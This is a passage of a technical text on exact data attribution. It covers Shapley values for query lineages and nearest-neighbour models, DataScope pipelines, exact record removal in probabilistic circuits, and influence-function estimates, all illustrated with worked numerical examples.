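
A query counts as fully solved only if the program finishes for every row of its result, so a few difficult rows can greatly reduce the number of queries solved. Most lineages were already easy. On the IMDB lineages that ExaShap could solve, its median time was 3 milliseconds, compared with 6 milliseconds for the new program. But at the 99th percentile, ExaShap took 44 seconds and the new program took 0.57 seconds. The new program also solved 79% of the IMDB lineages that ExaShap failed to solve, in a median time of 13 seconds.

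### Queries that return a number

If a query returns a sum or a count, we can score each row of the result separately and add up the scores, because the Shapley value is linear. This doesn't work for a maximum or an average. Standke and Kimelfeld (2025), in *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries*, determine which queries allow the scores to be computed in polynomial time for each kind of aggregate, again for queries that use no table twice.

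For a query that lists every pair of a listed film and a listed actor, with the film's revenue, the scores for total revenue are easy to compute, but the scores for maximum revenue can be #P-hard. If the query instead lists every actor who appears in at least one listed film, the scores for the maximum age are easy to compute, but the scores for the average age can be #P-hard. An algorithm for the maximum can divide the database by film and combine the results, but the average must count each actor only once, even if the actor appears in several films.

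Abramovich and colleagues' program handles sums, counts, minimums and maximums. In tests that added artificial numbers to the academic and IMDB queries, it computed Banzhaf values for 100% of the academic sums and 95% of the IMDB sums, but for only 78% and 62% of the maximums.

### Three training points

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new example the label of the closest training point. The training data is the model, so we can remove a point without refitting, and the order of the other points by distance stays the same. We can therefore treat a prediction much like the answer to a database query.

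Suppose a test example has three training points, t₁, t₂ and t₃, in order of distance. The first and third have the correct label. The prediction is right if

t₁ ∨ (¬t₁ ∧ ¬t₂ ∧ t₃),

where each variable is true if that point is in the training set. An empty training set counts as wrong. The circuit is decomposable, and the ¬t₁ makes it deterministic. With more points, we add one term for each correctly labelled point, saying that it is present and all nearer points are absent. No two of these terms can be true together. As an ordered decision diagram, the circuit is a chain with at most one node per point.

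With three points, we can check the scores by listing all six orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | Gain from t₁ | Gain from t₂ | Gain from t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁, t₂, t₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t₁, t₃, t₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t₂, t₁, t₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t₂, t₃, t₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t₃, t₁, t₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| t₃, t₂, t₁ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

The wrongly labelled point does harm only when it is added to a set that contains t₃ but not t₁. Deleting one point at a time from the full set would miss both this harm and the value of t₃, because only deleting t₁ changes the prediction.

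### The recursion for any number of points

In 2019 Jia and colleagues showed how to compute the values of all N training points in time of order N log N, most of which goes on sorting the points by distance. Their method covers the K nearest neighbours, with the value of a coalition equal to the number of correctly labelled points among its K nearest, divided by K. Let uᵢ be 1 if the i-th nearest point has the correct label and 0 otherwise. If N is at least K, the values are

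φ_N = u_N / N
φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁) / max(i, K).

The farthest point is among the neighbours only if fewer than K points arrive before it. This has probability K/N, and the point then contributes u_N/K.

For the other values, we compare neighbouring points i and i + 1. Swapping one for the other in a coalition changes the result only if their labels differ and the coalition contains fewer than K nearer points. There are i − 1 nearer points, and under the Shapley weights the number of them in the coalition is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to i − 1. The probability that it is less than K is therefore min(i, K)/i. Multiplying this by (uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁)/K gives the difference in the formula.

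In our example with K = 1, the recursion starts with φ₃ = 1/3, then gives φ₂ = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 and φ₁ = −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. With K = 2, the values are 1/3, −1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1/2 because one of the two nearest points has the right label. For a whole test set, we can average the values over the test examples because the Shapley value is linear.

### Neighbours with different weights

Many nearest-neighbour models give closer points more weight. A regression model predicts the weighted average of its neighbours' target values, and the total weight in the denominator varies between coalitions. The previous exact method listed every set of K neighbours, which takes time of order Nᴷ. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, avoid this by grouping sets with the same total weight.

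They illustrate the idea with four points that have weights 2, 1, 1 and 2 and targets 6, 3, 8 and 4. The correct answer for the test example is 5, and K is 2. Subtracting 5 from each target and multiplying by the point's weight gives 2, −2, 3 and −2. A pair's prediction error is the sum of its two numbers divided by its total weight. Four pairs have total weight 3, and their sums are 0, 5, −4 and 1. Because these pairs have the same total weight, a single division gives the sum of their squared errors, (0 + 25 + 16 + 1)/9 = 14/3.

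For each group, the algorithm stores the number of sets, the total of their sums and the total of the squared sums. These three numbers are enough to update the group when another point is added to every set, because (R + r)² = R² + 2rR + r². If the weights take W evenly spaced levels, computing all N values takes time of order WK²N after sorting. With 100,000 points, 8 levels and K = 5, the program took 8.5 seconds per test example.

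For weights that can be any positive number, few sets have the same total weight A. Lyu and Peng use the identity

1/A² = ∫ t e^(−tA) dt,

with t running from 0 to infinity. For a fixed t, e^(−tA) is a product with one factor per neighbour, so the algorithm no longer has to track total weights. Quadrature then gives all the values within a chosen error. The guarantee for this fast algorithm assumes exact arithmetic. With ordinary computer arithmetic, the error stayed within the tolerance in all 72,000 test runs, and a slower version has a proof that includes rounding.

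Some exact values are too long to write down in practice. Lyu and Peng construct cases with n + 1 training points and n-bit weights in which one value, as a fraction in lowest terms, has a denominator of at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ bits. If the loss is absolute error instead of squared error, computing a value is #P-hard even when all the weights are equal, provided K can grow with N.

They also compared the exact values with estimates from randomly sampled orders, giving both methods the same computing time and 10 test examples. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, fell from 0.93 with 150 training points to 0.34 with 100,000. With 100 test examples it was higher, at 0.64 for 100,000 points. But sampling was just as good at finding deliberately corrupted targets, and removing the highest- or lowest-valued points and refitting the model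 showed no advantage for exact values. So sampling gets the ranking wrong, but the experiments don't show that the exact ranking is more useful.

### Data-preparation pipelines

A pipeline often produces the training points from the original records, for example by joining several tables or making rotated copies of each photograph. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) presents DataScope, which assigns Shapley values to the original records instead of the training points.

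The value of a record can differ from the sum of its points' values. Suppose t₁ and t₃ in our example are two copies of the same photograph. The prediction is then right exactly when that photograph is in the data, so the photograph has value 1 and the record behind t₂ has value 0. Adding the values of t₁ and t₃ would instead give 5/6 + 1/3 = 7/6.

DataScope annotates each training point with a formula specifying which original records it depends on, as in a query's lineage. It then builds additive decision diagrams, which are ordered decision diagrams with numbers on their edges. The sum of the numbers along a coalition's path is its output, which counts how many points with each label are at least as close to the test example as some boundary point.

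To value a record, DataScope enumerates the possible pairs of boundary points, one for the K-th nearest neighbour without the record and one for the K-th nearest with it. For each pair, it counts the coalitions of each size that produce each combination of label counts. The label counts determine the majority vote and therefore the change in accuracy. Counting takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of possible outputs.

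The table gives the resulting running times for N original records, with M training points where a record can produce several.

| Pipeline | K nearest neighbours | Single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Each record becomes one training point | N² | N log N |
| A record can become several training points | M²N² | N log N |
| Each record joins with one record from a side table | N⁴ | Not given separately |

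An example of the last kind is a spam filter that joins each email with a record about its sender. The diagram tests each sender before that sender's emails, which add nothing to the counts if the sender is absent. It stays small because each email has only one sender. If each record could join with many records on the other side, the pipeline could produce the hard "film ∧ actor" formulas. When all the joined points have the correct label, the prediction is right if at least one of them is present, so valuing the records is as hard as scoring facts for that query.

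### A nearest-neighbour stand-in for other models

For other models, DataScope replaces the final classifier with nearest neighbours. It also simplifies steps that depend on the whole dataset. For example, rescaling incomes by their minimum and maximum would give different results for each coalition, so DataScope computes these values once, on all the data, and reuses them. Karlaš and colleagues examined about 500,000 pipelines from Microsoft and found that the vast majority either already had one of the two simpler forms in the table or could be approximated this way.

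They tested the values by repairing faulty training records in order, starting with the lowest-valued, and measuring how quickly the model improved. The models were XGBoost, logistic regression and nearest neighbours. DataScope was up to 10,000 times faster than sampling methods that retrain the model, which often took an hour for only 1,000 records. Its ranking was about as effective for repairs as the rankings from those sampling methods, and often more effective.

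This shows that the stand-in is useful for finding bad data, but not how close its values are to the original model's. The 2e bound for a circuit that imitates a predictor applies here only if the two models' results are within e of each other on every coalition, and checking this would require training the original model on each one. Karlaš and colleagues expect the approximation to fail for models that rely on global properties of the data, such as the balance between groups in the population, and recommend sampling in such cases.

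### Networks trained by gradient descent

If we fix the random seed and the rules for ordering the data, whether a trained network classifies a test example correctly is also a Boolean function of which records are in the training set. We can write the whole training run as a Boolean circuit with one input per record and a size roughly proportional to the amount of computation. But this circuit is not decomposable, because each training step starts from weights that depend on the earlier records. After a few steps, almost every gate depends on many of the same inputs.

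A nearest-neighbour diagram stays small because it only has to store a few label counts or a total weight for the points already processed. For gradient descent, it would have to store all the network's weights, which usually differ between subsets of records. No known method compiles training by gradient descent into a compact deterministic, decomposable circuit.

A common compromise is to compute nearest-neighbour Shapley values on features from a pretrained network. These values are exact for the nearest-neighbour model if the network's training data stays fixed. But if the network was also trained on the records being valued, removing one should change the features too, and the calculation ignores that effect. Some probabilistic circuits avoid this problem because their weights are ratios of counts, which we can update exactly when a record is removed.

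## The exact effect of removing a record from a circuit's training data

A record's leave-one-out effect is the change in a model's output when only that record is deleted from the training data. Most models have to be retrained to compute this effect exactly. Training a deterministic circuit with a fixed structure consists only of counting, so we can subtract a record's contribution exactly.

### Weights that are ratios of counts

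Maximum-likelihood training sets the weights to make the training records as probable as possible. In a smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuit, each complete record corresponds to a single walk through the circuit, and its probability is the product of the weights on that walk. The probability of the dataset is therefore a product in which each weight appears once for every record whose walk includes it.

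No two sums share a weight, so we can optimise each sum separately. If n records reach a sum and n_C of them take input C, we choose the weights w_C, which must add up to 1, to maximise the total of n_C log w_C over all inputs. The solution is w_C = n_C / n, the share of records that take that input.

Peharz, Gens and Domingos (2014) derive this formula for deterministic circuits in *Learning Selective Sum-Product Networks*. They prefer "selective" because "deterministic" wrongly suggests that some observed variables determine others. If no record reaches a sum, its weights don't affect the likelihood, and Peharz et al. set them all equal.

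Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams*, attach probabilities to the branches of an SDD and prove that the count ratios are the only weights that maximise the likelihood. Their example uses the course choices of 100 students. Thirty took Logic, and of these, 24 took Knowledge Representation and 12 took Probability. Three of those 12 also took AI. None of the students took Logic, Probability and AI without Knowledge Representation, but the circuit treats Knowledge Representation as independent of the other two courses among students of Logic. It therefore gives this combination a probability of

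30/100 × 6/30 × 12/30 × 3/12 = 0.6%.

If we remove one student who took all four courses, the probability becomes

29/99 × 6/29 × 11/29 × 2/11 = 0.42%.

### Six training records

One example is a naive Bayes model with an observed class Y and two features, X₁ and X₂. Its training records, written as the values of Y, X₁ and X₂, are 111, 110, 101, 000, 010 and 001. The circuit has five sums, one for the class and one for each feature within each class. Each record reaches three of them.

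For a new case with X₁ = X₂ = 1, class 1 contributes 3/6 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 and class 0 contributes 3/6 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18, so the probability of class 1 is 0.8. Without record 111, class 1 contributes 2/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/10 and class 0 contributes 3/5 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/15, and the probability of class 1 falls to 0.6.

Removing 000 also lowers the probability of class 1, to 8/11, although 000 belongs to class 0. This record was evidence that the features are rare in class 0. Without it, each feature occurs in half of the class 0 records instead of a third.

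Removing 010 raises the probability to 1. No remaining record in class 0 has X₁ = 1, so the model regards the combination as impossible in that class. One missing record cannot justify such certainty, and the usual remedy is to smooth the counts. Laplace smoothing, which Peharz and colleagues mention, adds a constant to every count. Kisa and colleagues instead spread the weight of a single imaginary record evenly over all possible states. The table gives the probability of class 1 under each rule:

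| Record removed | No smoothing | One imaginary record | One added to every count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.764 | 0.692 |
| 111 | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.540 |
| 110 or 101 | 0.750 | 0.716 | 0.637 |
| 000 | 0.727 | 0.698 | 0.658 |
| 010 or 001 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.793 |

Without smoothing, removing 111 and removing 010 each change the probability by 0.2, in opposite directions. With one added to every count, removing 111 has the larger effect. The effects are therefore exact only for a given learning algorithm, including its smoothing rule.

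To delete a record, a program only has to subtract 1 from each count on that record's walk. One sweep of the updated circuit then gives the new value of any marginal query. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines exact removal as obtaining the model that retraining from scratch would have produced, and subtracting counts meets this definition for single records and for groups.

A record's effect on a prediction is different from how well the record fits the distribution. With one added to every count, the model gives 111 and 000 the same probability, 0.18, but removing 111 changes the prediction more than four times as much as removing 000. *Membership Circuits* (Wittelsbach, Skryagin et al., 2026) uses probabilistic circuits to compute exact p-values for the hypothesis that data belong to a distribution. Such a test can identify an unusual record, but it doesn't measure the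 record's effect on a prediction.

### Shapley values of a log-probability

For some outputs of a deterministic circuit, the records' Shapley values have a simple formula too.

Let the value of a coalition T be the log-probability that the circuit, trained on T alone, gives to a complete test record t. We need smoothed counts here, because small coalitions would often give t a probability of zero. If we add α to every count, the value is

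v(T) = Σ [log(a_T + α) − log(b_T + mα)],

where the sum runs over the circuit's sums on the walk of t. For each of them, b_T is the number of records in T that reach it, a_T is the number that also take the same input as t, and m is the number of inputs.

Because the Shapley value is linear, we can score each logarithm separately. Each one depends only on how many members of a certain group are in the coalition. By the dummy axiom, records outside the group get nothing. By symmetry and efficiency, the members share the total change equally. If a and b are the counts in the full dataset, each sum on the walk of t therefore contributes

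- (1/a) log((a + α)/α) to every record that takes the same input as t, and
- −(1/b) log((b + mα)/(mα)) to every record that reaches the sum.

Adding these shares gives exact Shapley values without considering any coalitions. The work is at most proportional to the number of records times the number of sums on the walk.

In the six-record example, let t be 111 and α be 1. At the class sum, each of the three records in class 1 gains ⅓ log 4 = 0.462, and all six records lose ⅙ log 4 = 0.231. At each feature sum, the two records that match t gain ½ log 3 = 0.549, and all three records in class 1 lose ⅓ log 2.5 = 0.305. The training record 111 matches t at every sum, so its score is (0.462 − 0.231) + 2 × (0.549 − 0.305) = 0.719.

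The same method gives Shapley values for the log-odds of a prediction, because the log-odds are the difference between the log-probabilities of two complete records, here 111 and 011.

| Training record | Score for the log-probability of 111 | Score for the log-odds of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.719 | 0.950 |
| 110 and 101, each | 0.169 | 0.401 |
| 000 | −0.231 | 0.149 |
| 010 and 001, each | −0.231 | −0.544 |
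| Sum of all six | 0.365 | 0.811 |

The records in class 0 all have the same score in the middle column, because they only affect how common class 1 is. The log-odds also depend on how likely the features are under each class, which gives 000 a positive score and makes 010 and 001 count against class 1.

*Local Shapley* (2026) restricts the calculation for other models to the training points relevant to a given prediction. The circuit's structure determines which records are relevant to each logarithm, and leaving out the others causes no error.

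The formula does not extend to the probability of class 1 itself, or to the log-probability of a partly known record, because both involve a sum over several walks. For a naive Bayes model with d features, the probability depends on 2(d + 1) counts, so we can group the coalitions by those counts in polynomial time for any fixed d, though the exponent grows with d. Lyu and Peng credit a 2014 paper with the general principle that Shapley values take polynomial time if we can compute a coalition's value in one pass over the players, storing a state with few possible values.

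A single unsmoothed weight is an easier case. It has the same form as the fraction of neighbours with the correct label, which *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies for a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses all points within a fixed distance. The paper derives an exact formula that needs only three counts and gives the scores of all records in linear time.

### When the records also determine the structure

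So far, the circuit's structure has not depended on the data. Peharz and colleagues also learn the structure, by making small changes to a circuit as long as each change improves the log-likelihood minus a penalty for the circuit's size. Deleting a record can therefore change which structure the search selects.

Suppose a learner decides separately for each feature whether it depends on the class, and subtracts a penalty of 0.2 from the log-likelihood for each dependence. With all six records and no smoothing, each dependence raises the log-likelihood by 0.340, so the learner keeps both. Without 111, each raises it by only 0.069, so the learner drops both. The features then give no information about the class, so the probability of class 1 is its share of the remaining records, 2/5. Removing 111 therefore lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, whereas with a fixed structure it fell only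 to 0.6.

*Certified Data Removal in Sum-Product Networks* (Becker and Liebig, 2022) shows how to remove a record exactly even when the data determine the structure. It uses the LearnSPN algorithm, which creates sums by clustering the records and products by looking for independent groups of variables. The weights are the clusters' shares of the records, so they are again ratios of counts, although the circuit need not be deterministic and the weights need not maximise the likelihood.

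Becker and Liebig's algorithm stores the data and the decision behind every node. To delete a record, it starts at the top and checks whether each decision would have been the same without that record. If so, it updates the counts and continues downwards. If not, it retrains the part of the circuit below that node. They prove that the result matches retraining from scratch if both use the same random seed.

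They tested this by training on 1,000 records and deleting 100 of them one after another. On all five datasets, the algorithm was faster than retraining, but the time saved ranged from 58% on a small wine dataset to only 10% on a plant dataset. The deletions took 6,160 seconds on the plant data, or about a minute each. Shapley values are even harder to compute, because every coalition could produce a different structure, and the formula based on shared logarithms no longer applies.

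### Hidden variables

If a circuit is not deterministic, several walks can produce the same record, and we can't tell from the data which one did. The likelihood is then a product of sums, and we can't optimise the weights separately. *A Unified Approach for Learning the Parameters of Sum-Product Networks* (2016) writes the likelihood as a ratio of two polynomials with positive coefficients, so we have to fit the weights by optimisation instead of counting.

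A common method is expectation-maximisation (EM). *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks* (Peharz, Gens and colleagues, 2016) justifies it by treating each sum as a hidden variable. EM divides each record among the possible walks according to the current weights, recalculates the weights from these fractional counts, and repeats.

Subtracting fractional counts in the same way gives the wrong answer. Suppose each toss comes from one of two coins, which show heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, and training estimates only the first coin's share of the tosses. The data are three heads and two tails. The best share is ½, because it makes the overall probability of heads 0.6, which matches the data. EM then assigns 75% of each head and 12.5% of each tail to the first coin, for a total of 2.5 tosses out of 5.

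If we remove a tail, the remaining tosses are ¾ heads, so the first coin's correct share is 0.75. Subtracting the tail's 12.5% gives 2.375 tosses out of 4, a share of only 0.594. At the correct share, the first coin gets 90% of each head and 30% of the remaining tail. Removing one record has changed the fractions of all the others, so we have to run EM again. Larger models can also have several local optima, and EM may reach a different one after the deletion.

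### Influence estimates for neural networks

Neural networks trained by gradient descent have no counts to subtract, so researchers often estimate the effect of removing a record. They calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in the record's weight in the training loss, a derivative called the influence function, and then extrapolate linearly to a weight of zero.

For large networks, earlier methods could only approximate the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it exactly by differentiating through the entire training run. But an exact derivative is still only an estimate of what deletion would do. The six-record circuit illustrates the difference, since we can calculate both. The table gives changes in the log-odds of class 1, with one added to every count:

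| Record removed | Exact change | Estimate from the exact derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | −0.652 | −0.517 |
| 110 or 101 | −0.247 | −0.183 |
| 000 | −0.159 | −0.150 |
| 010 or 001 | +0.535 | +0.350 |

The estimates rank the records correctly but are 5% to 35% too small. The error comes from approximating each logarithm with a straight line. It shrinks quickly as the counts grow, to about 0.05% for the logarithm of a count of 1,000.

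Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, trained further on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. These tests removed many records at once, so they don't directly measure the method's accuracy for a single record. It also requires a smooth training process, in which small changes to the records' weights have only small effects on the derivative. Many standard training procedures need changes to meet this condition.

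The comparison with retraining also requires fixing the random choices made in training. Training a network usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data can give different models. Ilyas and Engstrom fix these choices and ask how one specific model would have changed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the distribution of possible outputs with and without a record.

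When training is random, removing a record can change both the average prediction and how much predictions vary between training runs. In one experiment, a simple regression task, removing one point changed the average prediction most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A ranking based on average effects would have missed the second point's importance. For a deterministic circuit with a fixed structure and smoothed counts, the training data determine every weight, so each deletion has a single effect and there is no distribution to estimate.
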